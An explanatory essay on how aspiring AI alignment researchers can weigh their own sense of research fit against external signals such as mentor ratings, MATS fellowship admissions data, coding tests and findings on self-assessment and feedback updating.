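# Checking self-assessed research fit against mentor feedback, work trials and funding decisions

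## What a claim of research fit asserts and how it can be tested

AI alignment research is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of neural networks, control researchers design safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its operators, and others measure dangerous capabilities or develop mathematical theory. Newcomers choose among these directions partly by what they think they are good at. Other people also judge their fit when they apply for a fellowship, take a test, start a job or ask for a grant. Each of these judgments is an external signal, meaning evidence from someone else about a person's fit for the work. Researchers can check their opinion of themselves against these signals if they know exactly what they are claiming and how much weight a given signal deserves.

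Suppose a researcher named Ana says, "I should work on interpretability because I am unusually good at it." She is claiming both that interpretability matters enough to deserve another researcher and that she would do the work better than most people who might do it. In *Personal fit*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours calculates total impact by multiplying the average impact of an option by the person's fit with it. If Ana would be average in one direction but in the top 30% in another, and the top 30% there produce twice the average, the second can be the better choice even if the first is up to twice as important.

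Only the claim about Ana is at issue here. The people who assess her can do little to settle whether interpretability matters. A mentor who leads an interpretability team decided long ago that it does, and judges her work on that assumption.

### Personal fit and comparative advantage

Personal fit is how well a person would perform in a given line of work, compared with others who might do it. 80,000 Hours used to define it as the ratio of a person's long-term productivity in a job to the average productivity of others likely to take it. Its current guide, *How to get good at something useful*, compares the person with the typical worker in the field and adds the condition "if you work at it". Under both definitions, a claim of fit is about future performance, after practice, and a beginner's present work is only a rough guide to that. Beth Barnes, who ran an evaluations project at the Alignment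 Research Center, writes in an appendix to the early-2023 essay *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that, as a manager, she usually wants to know how fast a candidate is growing, which she finds harder to assess than skill.

Fit also depends on the comparison group. Ana may be the best in her university reading group but ordinary among the applicants for the post she wants. The forum post *comparative advantage in the talent market* describes a common mistake in which people compare themselves with gifted friends for one kind of work and with a wider population for another.

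Comparative advantage is the work in which a person's edge over others is largest, or their deficit smallest. It need not be the work they do best. Imagine that Ana and a colleague, Ben, are the only candidates for one place in interpretability and one in control, and that they would produce these (invented) amounts of useful research a year:

| | Interpretability | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 |
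| Ben | 4 | 1 |

Ana is better than Ben at both interpretability and control, and she is best at interpretability. But she should work on control, because she outproduces Ben by four units there and by only two in interpretability. Together they produce 9 units with Ana on control and Ben on interpretability, and 7 if they swap.

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives a similar example with research and outreach jobs and explains when the reasoning fails. In Ana's case, the reasoning depends on each team having only one place. If the interpretability team could use both people fully, they would produce 10 units there and nobody should move. It also depends on Ben responding to her choice. If he will take the control job whatever she does, Ana adds nothing by competing for it and should stay with interpretability.

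This makes comparative advantage much harder to check than personal fit. To estimate her fit, Ana needs to know roughly where she stands among interpretability researchers. To estimate her comparative advantage, she also needs to know how well the other candidates would do in each of their options, which almost nobody can observe. 80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers how much better she is than the next candidate, and what the other candidates would do if they lost the job to her. The essay *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* is more sceptical. It argues that the case of two friends and two jobs is rare, and that the theory has led people astray more often than it has helped them. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above, where a small change in the assumptions reverses the advice.

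### General ability and match

Performance in a research direction has a part that carries over to any direction, general ability, and a part specific to one direction, team or mentor, match. Directions also differ in how much people produce in them on average, and any single judgment contains noise. Put together:

observed performance = overall average + direction effect + general ability + match + noise

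Statisticians call this model generalizability theory and apply it to people who perform several tasks. In *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed-effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*, Rast and Clayson (2026) describe its standard form, in which one residual term contains both match and noise. If each person does each task only once, the two can't be separated using the data.

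The table of Ana and Ben has no noise, so the parts can be worked out by hand. The overall average is 4. Interpretability averages 5 and control 3, which gives direction effects of +1 and −1. Ana averages 5.5 and Ben 2.5, so their general abilities are +1.5 and −1.5. For Ana in interpretability these add up to 6.5, but she produces 6, so her match there is −0.5. In control it is +0.5. Ana's output in interpretability is the highest in the table, even though interpretability suits her less than control does, relative to Ben.

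An interpretability mentor sees only the left-hand column. The mentor would compare 6 with 4 and rightly praise Ana, since her personal fit includes her general ability. But the praise wouldn't help her choose a direction, even if it came from ten interpretability mentors. Averaging their ratings would largely remove the noise, but the result would still combine her general ability with her match with interpretability. A brilliant researcher with a poor match can have the same total as a middling one with an excellent match.

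Ratings from two research directions test fit better than a rating from one. Subtracting Ana's control rating from her interpretability rating cancels out her general ability, which contributes to both. The result reflects how much better she matches one direction than the other, which is what she wants to know, but it also includes any difference between the directions themselves and the noise in both ratings. She needs other people's ratings for comparison to remove the difference between directions, because an 8 from one mentor and a 6 from another may only mean that the second mentor marks harder.

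The noise is more stubborn. If the errors are independent and equally large, their variance doubles in the subtraction, while the general ability that made up much of the real difference between people has gone. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the standard formula for two measures with equal spread:

reliability of the difference = (r₁ + r₂ − 2c) / (2 − 2c)

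Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two ratings (the share of the variation in each that reflects real differences between people), and c is the correlation between them. With reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6, the difference between the ratings has a reliability of only 0.5. Doubling the number of independent judgments in each direction raises it to about 0.67. *The reliability paradox* describes the same loss in laboratory tasks, where subtracting one highly correlated measure from another removes real variation between people along with the baseline. The loss is smaller when the ratings are precise and people's rankings really change between directions.

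The clearest measurements of how much they change come from schoolteachers. Laverde, Mykerezi and colleagues (2026), in *Match Effects and the Gains from Alternative Job Assignments*, followed 823 teachers in a large US school district and used differences in driving time to schools as a source of nearly random assignment. A teacher one standard deviation better in general effectiveness raised pupils' mathematics scores by 0.12 standard deviations. A match one standard deviation better on pupils' recorded characteristics raised scores by 0.08, and a match one standard deviation better in other ways raised them by 0.07. Jackson (2013), in *Match Quality, Worker Productivity, and Worker Mobility*, estimated that the match between teacher and school has two-thirds of the explanatory power of teacher quality. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* found that physicians'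 rank order also differed considerably between two simulated scenarios, which were much shorter stretches of work.

None of these people were doing research, so the proportions may not carry over. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to research in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, which analysed 171,347 PhD applications to one university. Applicants who made an average-sized move from their field had a chance of admission 0.80 percentage points lower than those who stayed, with grades and other credentials held constant, against a baseline of 15.0%. Once enrolled, they graduated at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time, but the researchers found no clear difference in publications or citations. Prior training in the field therefore seems to be one part of match, with a modest effect, and a person can acquire it.

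### The signals and the people who decide

In a mentored fellowship, newcomers do research under an experienced researcher for some months, and the mentors usually have the main say in who gets in. At MATS, a large AI safety fellowship, each mentor or mentoring team runs a stream, and the programme compares its admissions to applying to PhD supervisors. A work test is a set task of a few hours that the employer or mentor grades. In a work trial, the candidate does the actual job under observation for days or months, and the prospective manager then decides whether to continue. A research grant pays for a proposed project, and the funder's staff or advisers decide whether to award it.

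These judges differ in what they look for. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) is an unsigned analysis, dated 10 May, whose pages look partly machine-written. One part, *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, reports that interpretability streams' choices followed applicants' mathematics scores most closely, whereas control streams gave the most weight to software engineering and soft skills. The samples are small. Interpretability streams ranked 41 of their 604 applicants and control streams 59 of 627, and only about 325 applicants in each group had complete scores. The analysis also contradicts itself on how control streams treat mathematics. Still, the broad pattern is what one would expect, and it means a stream's decision depends on match as well as ability.

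### Measures of a signal's quality

Validity is how strongly a signal correlates with the later performance it is meant to predict. In 80,000 Hours' table of hiring methods, taken from a century of studies, structured interviews, which rate every candidate against the same pre-defined traits, have a validity of 0.42, and unstructured interviews have 0.19. If interview scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.42 means that a candidate who interviews better than average has only about a 64% chance of performing better than average, compared with 50% by chance.

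Reliability is how far two judges, or one judge on two occasions, agree about the same person. In the model that Rast and Clayson describe, it is the variance due to real differences between people, divided by that variance plus the residual variance per judgment. If the two variances are equal, one judgment has a reliability of 0.5 and the average of four has 0.8. Reliability also limits validity, because a signal cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability, which is about 0.71 for a reliability of 0.5. High reliability does not guarantee high validity, since two reviewers may agree about Ana only because the famous university on her CV impressed them both.

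*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* gives rough evidence of how much one judge's ratings change over time. An anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people from past meetings and scored, on a ten-point scale, how promising each had seemed then and how promising each seemed now. The average score hardly changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, which is large when most scores lay between 5 and 8. The two people who now ranked highest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the early scores from memory, and the people had developed in the meantime, so the exercise can't separate unreliable judgment from real change.

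The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was selected scores higher on a measure than a randomly chosen person who was not. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the medical version, which compares sick and healthy people. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. Suppose three successful applicants scored 5, 7 and 9 on a test and two unsuccessful ones scored 4 and 6. The successful applicant scored higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The AUC measures how well the test predicts selection, not whether the selectors chose good researchers.

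A correlation weakens when it is measured only among people who have already passed a selection, an effect called range restriction. If a test correlates 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the top tenth on that test, the correlation among those admitted drops to about 0.23 on bell-curve assumptions, because they differ little on the test. Range restriction also lowers AUC. *MATS fellow selection* reports that a composite application score had an AUC of 0.82 across the whole pool and 0.68 among applicants who had reached the final stage. The 0.82 is inflated, because the programme had used the same score to decide who reached that stage.

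A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the person fits than if they do not. Habibzadeh explains that multiplying the odds before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it. Say a fellowship admits 30% of the applicants who would do well in its field and 10% of those who would not. An offer has a likelihood ratio of 3. If Ana has a 20% chance of being a good fit before the result, or odds of 1 to 4, an offer raises her odds to 3 to 4, a chance of about 43%. A rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 divided by 0.9, or 0.78. It lowers her chance only to about 16%, because this fellowship rejects most of the people who fit.

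## How accurately people judge their own ability and read feedback

Ana has an opinion of her own ability before anyone else judges it. How much an outside signal can add depends on how accurate that opinion is. Thousands of psychology studies have compared people's self-ratings with their measured performance, though few of the participants were researchers.

### Self-ratings and measured performance

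*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, most of which covered a single area, such as schoolwork, sport, medicine or employment. Each compared people's ratings of their own ability with an outside measure, such as a test score, a grade or a supervisor's evaluation. The data covered more than 330,000 people, according to Iowa State University (2014). The average correlation between self-ratings and outside measures was 0.29, and all but one of the meta-analyses found a correlation between 0.09 and 0.39. Mabe and West (1982) found the same average across 55 studies, but the individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

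If self-ratings and ability both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.29 between them means that someone who rates themselves above average has about a 59% chance of being above average. The equivalent figures for interviews in 80,000 Hours' table are 64% for structured interviews and 56% for unstructured ones. The comparison is rough because the underlying studies measured performance in different ways. Measurement error also makes people's self-knowledge look somewhat weaker than it is. In the ten meta-analyses that reported both corrected and uncorrected correlations, correcting for this error raised the average from 0.27 to 0.35.

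Zell and Krizan also looked at the conditions under which people judge themselves more accurately:

| More accurate | Correlation | Less accurate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a specific ability | 0.28 | Rating ability in general | 0.18 |
| Objectively scored task | 0.30 | Task that another person judges | 0.22 |
| Familiar task | 0.32 | Unfamiliar task | 0.26 |
| Simple task | 0.32 | Complex task | 0.20 |
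| Rating after the task | 0.29 | Rating before the task | 0.27 |

Some of these comparisons rest on only two meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. But most of them fit the explanation that people know their ability better when they have had clear feedback on it. The highest correlation, 0.63, was for competence in a foreign language, where speakers find out quickly whether others understand them. A later and much larger synthesis, *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, found a lower correlation of 0.47 across 67 studies, which is still well above the general average. Accuracy depended partly on whether people had training and what criteria they used to rate themselves.

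A newcomer who believes "I would be a good alignment researcher" is making a general judgment about complex, unfamiliar work that other people will assess. Each of these conditions makes self-assessment less accurate, so a correlation of about 0.2 between self-assessed and actual ability is a more realistic guess than 0.29. Ana could judge her ability more accurately by asking narrower questions, such as whether she could reproduce the main result of a particular interpretability paper in a week.

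Attempting the task is unlikely to correct Ana's self-assessment on its own. People judged themselves hardly more accurately after a task than before it. Zell and Krizan suggest that this is because people's existing opinions of themselves affect how they experience the task. People who think poorly of themselves find a task harder than confident people who perform equally well. Ana needs someone to check the result, or a task whose outcome is obvious.

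### The Dunning-Kruger effect

A correlation between self-ratings and performance shows whether people who rate themselves highly tend to perform well, but not whether people overrate themselves on average. If everyone rated themselves 20 points above their true score, the correlation would be perfect.

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning made the best-known claim about this kind of bias in 1999. In their tests of humour, grammar and logic, people in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that unskilled people fail to notice their mistakes because noticing them takes the same skills as doing the task well.

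Much of this pattern would appear even if unskilled people were no worse than others at judging themselves. Suppose people's self-rankings correlate 0.29 with their true rankings at every level of skill, and people have no general tendency to overrate themselves. On bell-curve assumptions, the bottom quarter would still place themselves at about the 40th percentile on average, and the top quarter at about the 60th. This is regression to the mean, in which people who are extreme on one of two loosely related measures tend to be closer to average on the other. If everyone also rates themselves 20 points too high, the bottom quarter place themselves at about the 60th percentile, close to what Kruger and Dunning observed.

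Kruger and Dunning defended their original explanation in a follow-up with Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008). If the pattern is a statistical artefact, beginners and experts should judge themselves about equally accurately once any general bias is removed, whereas if Kruger and Dunning are right, beginners should be less accurate. The difference matters little for Ana in practice, since either way a beginner who feels like an expert has good reason to ask for an outside opinion.

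### How people update on good and bad news

Feedback can correct a mistaken self-rating only if people give it the right weight. Economists have tested whether people do this by giving them feedback that is sometimes wrong and telling them how often it is wrong, which lets the researchers calculate the correct response.

*Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2019) reports one such experiment with 326 people at New York University. They took a quiz of mathematical and verbal skills and estimated the chance that they had done well compared with others. They then saw three signals about whether they had done well, one at a time, and revised their estimate after each. Each signal had a two-thirds chance of being true. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates.

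A good signal here has a likelihood ratio of two-thirds divided by one-third, or 2. Someone who follows Bayes' rule and starts at 50% should move to 67% after one good signal and 80% after two. A bad signal should take them from 50% to 33%. One good and one bad signal should leave them at 50%.

Two influential studies found that people respond differently to good and bad news about themselves, so the two don't cancel out. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), Eil and Rao gave people objective information about their own intelligence and beauty. People's beliefs moved roughly as Bayes' rule required after good news, but after bad news they paid little attention to how strong the evidence was and became reluctant to learn more. This difference disappeared when the information was not about themselves. In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), Möbius and co-authors asked people how likely they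 were to have scored in the top half on an intelligence test. People gave good news more weight than bad, and updated too little on both. Both errors were much smaller in a control experiment that did not involve their own ability.

Even a modest imbalance in how someone responds to good and bad news adds up. Suppose Ana multiplies her odds by 1.8 after good news and divides them by 1.4 after bad news, when the correct figure for both is 2. If she starts at 50% and receives one piece of each, she ends at 56%. After five of each she is at 78%, when she should still be at 50%.

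Later experiments have not settled whether people give good news more weight than bad. Coutts found that people gave bad news more weight. They did the same when estimating the outcome of a dice roll, where they had no self-image to protect, which suggests a general error in handling probabilities. Their final estimates were also close to correct on average. *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation* (Kozakiewicz, 2024) lists four studies in which people favoured good news, three that found no difference, and two, including Coutts's, in which people favoured bad news. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, September 2026) reviews the literature and still calls the evidence mixed.

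One possible reason for the disagreement is that studies differ in whether people expect to find out the truth. Drobner (2022) gave 200 students an intelligence test and told half of them that they would learn their true rank at the end of the session. The other half knew they never would. Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, re-analysed the data and reproduced the original results. For each extra point of revision implied by Bayes' rule, students who would never learn their rank revised their beliefs by an extra 0.67 points after good news but only 0.08 after bad news. For students who would learn their rank, the figures were 0.53 and 0.65, which are not clearly different. But each of the four groups had only 50 students, and several of the main results lost statistical significance when Batmanov and Grigoryeva excluded people who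 had made basic errors in updating.

Researchers may have to wait years to learn their true ability, rather than until the end of the week, so their situation is closer to the condition in which students ignored bad news. But applicants rarely know how accurate a selection process is, and Qiao reports that Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025) found that people did not favour good news when the accuracy of the feedback was ambiguous. The laboratory evidence is therefore not enough to predict firmly whether a rejected researcher will react too much or too little.

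People can excuse bad feedback by doubting that it is accurate or that it matters. Kozakiewicz showed people a number that was either their true rank on an intelligence test or a random draw, and asked how likely it was to be their true rank. They thought flattering numbers were about 10 percentage points more likely to be genuine than unflattering ones. People who only imagined receiving each number showed no such preference. Applicants face a very similar question when they judge whether a decision reflected their ability or luck. *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information* found that people who received more bad news also played down how much the task revealed about them. A rejected applicant does the same by deciding that the fellowship never measured research ability, which may be true but would be equally true if they had been accepted.

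People can also protect their self-image before any feedback arrives. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2019), in *Protecting the Ego*, found that people chose forms of feedback that let them keep a high opinion of their ability. They give the example of a supervisor who praises good work and stays silent about bad work. A researcher with such a mentor can easily forget that silence is evidence of bad work.

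### Overconfidence in a specialty and underconfidence among newcomers

These findings leave open the possibility that researchers overrate their fit for the specialty they already have. Zell and Krizan explain that when an ability is loosely defined, people define it to suit themselves, so a good runner thinks of athleticism as mainly running. A mathematician could likewise come to see alignment as mainly a mathematical problem and conclude that mathematicians are the best people to solve it. Research directions are loosely defined enough to allow this, but the evidence for it comes from other kinds of ability. Some preference for one's own field may also be justified, since the study of PhD applicants who changed field suggests that prior training contributes modestly to fit.

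Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, argues by contrast in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that newcomers underrate themselves and take rejection too seriously. He had spoken to several people who gave up on the field after one or two programmes rejected them, and to others who were too scared to apply for any technical research post after one bad conversation with a well-known researcher.

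Chan argues first that evaluators know little about the candidates they judge. Reviewers in the first round of admissions to Berkeley's AI PhD programme are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application, and even a day of interviews covers only a few hours of someone's work. Taste in choosing research problems and the ability to manage a project hardly show on a CV. Some candidates happen to have practised a problem like the one they are given, while others are interviewed at a time of day when they think poorly. Organisations also reject people because they have run out of money or places, and Chan knows of a strong candidate who was rejected because of a clerical error and later hired for the same job. First impressions at conferences are even less reliable, because they depend on charm, reputation and whether the senior person is tired. Chan takes poor performance in an actual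 job more seriously, but points out that it can change with a different manager, team or period of life.

Chan then gives reasons why people underestimate their own ability. They give themselves little credit for work they are good at because it feels easy. They know all of their own failures but mostly hear about other people's successes, and they cannot feel the frustration of able colleagues who are stuck. They often don't know how high an employer's bar is, or whether the employer would take someone inexperienced. Low mood also lowers self-ratings, although he notes that an unusually elevated mood raises them. He suggests, more tentatively, that some anxious people hold on to a low opinion of themselves because it protects them from disappointment.

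Chan had many of these setbacks himself. In 2015, a workshop organiser told him that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. OpenAI rejected him for internships in 2017 and 2018 without an interview, and reviewers harshly criticised the first draft of his first paper. He became depressed during his PhD, did not enjoy his research, and took leave in January 2022 to work at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. By the time he wrote the essay, he was on the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center and had contributed in one year to at least five papers he was proud of.

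Beth Barnes, who led that team, had a harder start. She felt she was barely scraping through her computer science degree. She spent most of a summer research internship stuck on what she thought was a deep problem with an algorithm, but it turned out to be a simple bug of her own, and she concluded she was a poor fit for technical research. An AI lab declined to extend her fixed-term role and instead offered her a very junior job as an operations assistant. Twice, a manager who could have kept working with her chose not to.

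Her opinion of her coding improved partly when she began using simple tools she understood, and partly when she worked in pairs at a machine-learning bootcamp and saw that she was not much slower than people known for being good at coding. This supports Chan's point that people misjudge themselves when they cannot see how others work.

These histories prove that a researcher can do well after several rejections, which is all Chan claims, but they cannot show how often rejections are wrong. The invented fellowship from the previous section admits 30% of the applicants who would do well and 10% of those who would not. If 200 out of 1,000 applicants would do well, it rejects 140 of them and 720 of the others. Seventy per cent of the future good researchers would then have a rejection to report, but only 16% of the fellowship's rejections would be wrong.

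Measuring how often rejection is wrong would require following everyone who was rejected, including those who left the field. Chan's essay gathers testimonials from people who stayed and succeeded. It leaves out people who kept trying for years after rejection and got nowhere, as well as people who would have been excellent but gave up. Omitting the first group makes rejection look less accurate than it is, while omitting the second hides some of its mistakes. Chan's impression that newcomers lack confidence may also come from a skewed sample, because people who doubt themselves may be more likely to seek encouragement from a senior researcher.

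Both worries could still be justified, even about the same person. Ana could underrate her general ability because she compares herself with famous researchers, and overrate her match with interpretability because it is the only direction she has tried. Encouragement would then help with the first mistake but might strengthen the second. People who leave after one rejection have not necessarily misread it. A rejection from the invented fellowship should lower Ana's chance of being a good fit only slightly, but that could reasonably decide the matter if she was already close to choosing another career. It should not change her decision if she had been planning to stay at any chance above 5%.

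### What people know about themselves that others do not

Despite his doubts about self-assessment, Chan thinks that people have much more insight into themselves than any outside evaluator. A supervisor who sees slow progress, for example, may not know whether the student lacks ability, dislikes the project or is ill. Chan knew that depression, trouble organising his work and a dislike of Berkeley's academic culture had all affected the last two years of his PhD. He therefore had a reason to expect better results elsewhere, which someone who saw only his output would have lacked.

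Ana also knows more about her motivation than an interviewer does. She knows whether she reads interpretability papers when nobody has asked her to, and whether she still wants to work on a problem after a month of failed experiments. An interviewer mostly has to take her word for it, and every applicant has a reason to sound keen. Enjoyment matters to personal fit, even though it is different from ability, because fit is about performance after practice and enjoyment affects how long she is likely to persist.

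Ana can also see her rate of improvement over a longer period than most assessors, who meet her once or for a few months. She can repeat a task she did six months ago, such as reimplementing a published experiment, and compare her time and mistakes with those of the first attempt. Comparing two specific pieces of work is more reliable than going by a feeling of progress.

Ana's memory of what she enjoyed is easier to distort, since people play down the importance of a task after doing badly at it. If she decides in the week after a rejection that she never much liked interpretability, her notes from the months before are better evidence of whether she did.

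## What fellowship admissions, rejections and alumni records show

A fellowship's decision is often the first formal judgment a newcomer like Ana gets from people in the field. MATS's selection process is the best documented, because the unsigned analysis *MATS fellow selection* combines applications from five cohorts with mentors' ratings and publication records. Many of its results are based on a few dozen people, and its written conclusions sometimes disagree with its tables, which are safer to rely on.

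### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, roughly one in eighteen. The part of the analysis titled *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes three stages.

Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation, and chose the tracks that interested them, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A large language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. It also made an advisory recommendation for or against each applicant in each stream.

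A language model then graded the remaining applicants' materials against written criteria. On the empirical track, which 1,683 applicants had chosen, the grades went into a weighted score:

composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they want, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. The composite runs from 0 to 4.

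Suppose Ana's grades are 3 for research skills, 3 for machine-learning engineering, 2 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her technical execution score is 2.9. Her composite is 2.97 if her research experience is directly relevant and 2.37 if it is distant. The average finalist on the empirical track scored 2.46, so relevance alone can move her from well above that average to slightly below it. The composite therefore already includes a form of match, though one based on past experience and not aptitude.

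The roughly 600 people with the highest composite scores reached the final stage, and others joined them by special routes. The finalists, including 791 on the empirical track, applied to specific streams. Each stream reviewed its applicants and ranked the ones it wanted. MATS made offers to those near the top of the lists and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides the empirical-track applicants into fifths by composite score. In the top fifth, 29% received a ranking from at least one stream, compared with 8% in the next fifth and between 1% and 3% in each of the others. A high composite helped, but about 240 of the 338 people in the top fifth received no ranking, so even a strong applicant should have expected a rejection.

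### How streams differ in what they want

The coefficients in *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* show how strongly each kind of stream favoured particular skills at the final stage. With the other grades held constant, a grade one standard deviation higher went with odds of a ranking multiplied by these amounts:

| Grade | Interpretability streams | Control and oversight streams | Dangerous-capability evaluation streams |
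|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills × relevance | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

An applicant whose mathematics grade is one standard deviation above average and whose soft-skills grade is one below has 2.6 times the average applicant's odds with interpretability streams, but only 0.7 times with control streams. The samples are small, so the individual figures are imprecise. The 0.7 for soft skills in capability evaluations may well be due to chance, but the 3.2 for mathematics in interpretability is large enough to take more seriously.

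*How consistent are streams with the central composite?* shows that the composite is a poor guide to how a typical stream orders its favourites. For each of 25 streams, it correlates the stream's ranking of people with their composites. The median correlation is 0.20, and individual streams range from −0.60 to +0.88. This variation cannot show that streams have different tastes, because each stream ranked only 5 to 24 people, and correlations in such small groups vary widely by chance. The correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is what chance alone would produce if every stream followed the composite equally weakly.

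*Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports what happened to applicants who reached the streams despite missing the central bar. The summer applicants included 23 trainees of a mentor who runs a separate selection process. Streams ranked 5 of the 9 trainees who had passed the central bar and 8 of the 14 who had not, almost the same proportion. The mentor had probably seen more of the trainees' work than a written application contains, and familiarity may also have helped them. The sample is very small. Another 118 people reached the final stage because the language model had recommended them to particular streams. Streams ranked 11% of these people, compared with 19% of all empirical-track finalists.

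So some streams wanted people whom the central process would have excluded. If Ana applied only to interpretability streams and none ranked her, she has learned something about how she compares with their other applicants, mostly in mathematics and relevant research, but much less about how a control team would see her.

### The CodeSignal coding test

Mentors rated the chosen fellows on skill in their research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. These ratings are the closest available measure of how good the fellows turned out to be. Among other weaknesses, such ratings tend to reflect a mentor's overall impression of a fellow.

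MATS used a commercial coding test called CodeSignal in several rounds. It asks people to extend and reorganise existing code, according to yeedrag, a pseudonymous applicant who blogged about applying to several fellowships. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admissions and with mentors' ratings in the three cohorts before summer 2026:

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both |
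|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

The test predicted who got in, but not which of those admitted would be rated highly by mentors. The AUCs may be slightly inflated because the analysis gave zeros to applicants who had cheated. For summer 2026, when MATS used a different version of the test, *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports an AUC of 0.61 among finalists. Adding the test to the composite barely improved predictions of the streams' choices.

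The analysis calls the missing link with ratings a robust finding and advises MATS to drop the test or give it less weight. Range restriction offers a less damning explanation. Suppose the test really correlates 0.30 with performance among all applicants, and selection halves the spread of scores. The correlation left among fellows is

0.30 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.30² + 0.30² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.155

A study of 70 people would detect a correlation this small only about a quarter of the time, so no single cohort could rule out that a test is moderately useful.

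The average correlation across the three cohorts, weighted by size, is about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to +0.06, which excludes 0.155. If range restriction were the only problem and selection halved the spread, the true correlation among applicants could hardly be above 0.12.

Selection also distorts correlations because programmes admit people for several strengths at once, so someone who gets in with a poor test score is usually strong in another area. If coding and research ability are unrelated among applicants, each is scored from 1 to 3, and a programme admits anyone with a total of at least 5, then every fellow with a 2 for coding has a 3 for research. Fellows with a 3 for coding have either a 2 or a 3 for research, so the weaker coders among the fellows are on average the better researchers. An effect like this could hide a real benefit of coding skill.

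Mentors' ratings on separate qualities fit this explanation. In the three cohorts, test scores had almost no correlation with research execution (−0.09, −0.08 and −0.04) but correlated more negatively with commitment to the mission (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). MATS may have admitted weaker coders who cared a great deal about AI safety, along with some excellent coders who cared less, since coding skill itself is unlikely to make people care less. Experienced engineers may also have been newer to the field.

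The evidence therefore shows only that, among people MATS admitted, the test score did not help identify the better fellows. This is a narrower conclusion than the one in the analysis. The evidence does not show whether applicants with low scores would have struggled, because most of them never became fellows.

In summer 2026, people with CodeSignal scores in the top 10% could reach the final stage by a special route. Streams ranked 5 of the 14 who used it, compared with 19% of all empirical-track finalists, a difference that could easily be luck. The analysis counts the result as clear added value because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring finalists who had come by the normal route. But those 14 had an average composite of 0.06, compared with 2.55 for the strong coders, so the gap between the two groups can't be attributed to the coding test.

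A perfect coding score should do little to strengthen a claim that Ana is well suited to research. Yeedrag scored 600 out of 600 and did not get a MATS offer, but knew of people who got in with 500 or even 480. Yeedrag put the average applicant's score at 540, so many applicants probably scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish much between them.

### What the whole application predicts

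*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines CodeSignal coding-test scores with education and self-reported or reviewed skills. For the later two cohorts, it adds reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. Together, these features explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings in the first cohort (57 fellows), 34% in the second (67) and 26% in the third (55). The accompanying text puts the figure at under 25%, which is correct only for the first cohort.

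All three figures overestimate how well the same features would predict the ratings of new fellows. A regression with many features and few people always fits some chance patterns. If the analysis used five features in the first cohort and nine in the others, as its description suggests, useless features would on average have explained about 9%, 14% and 17%. The standard correction for this leaves roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

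The last two figures correspond to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.34, similar to the 0.42 for structured interviews in 80,000 Hours' table. Applications may therefore predict performance better than the analysis's pessimistic summary implies, at least when experienced people score them. The improvement after the first cohort coincided with the addition of the reviewers' scores. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, but research independence looked useful in both cohorts where it was measured. The cohorts were small, so the ranking of individual features could easily change.

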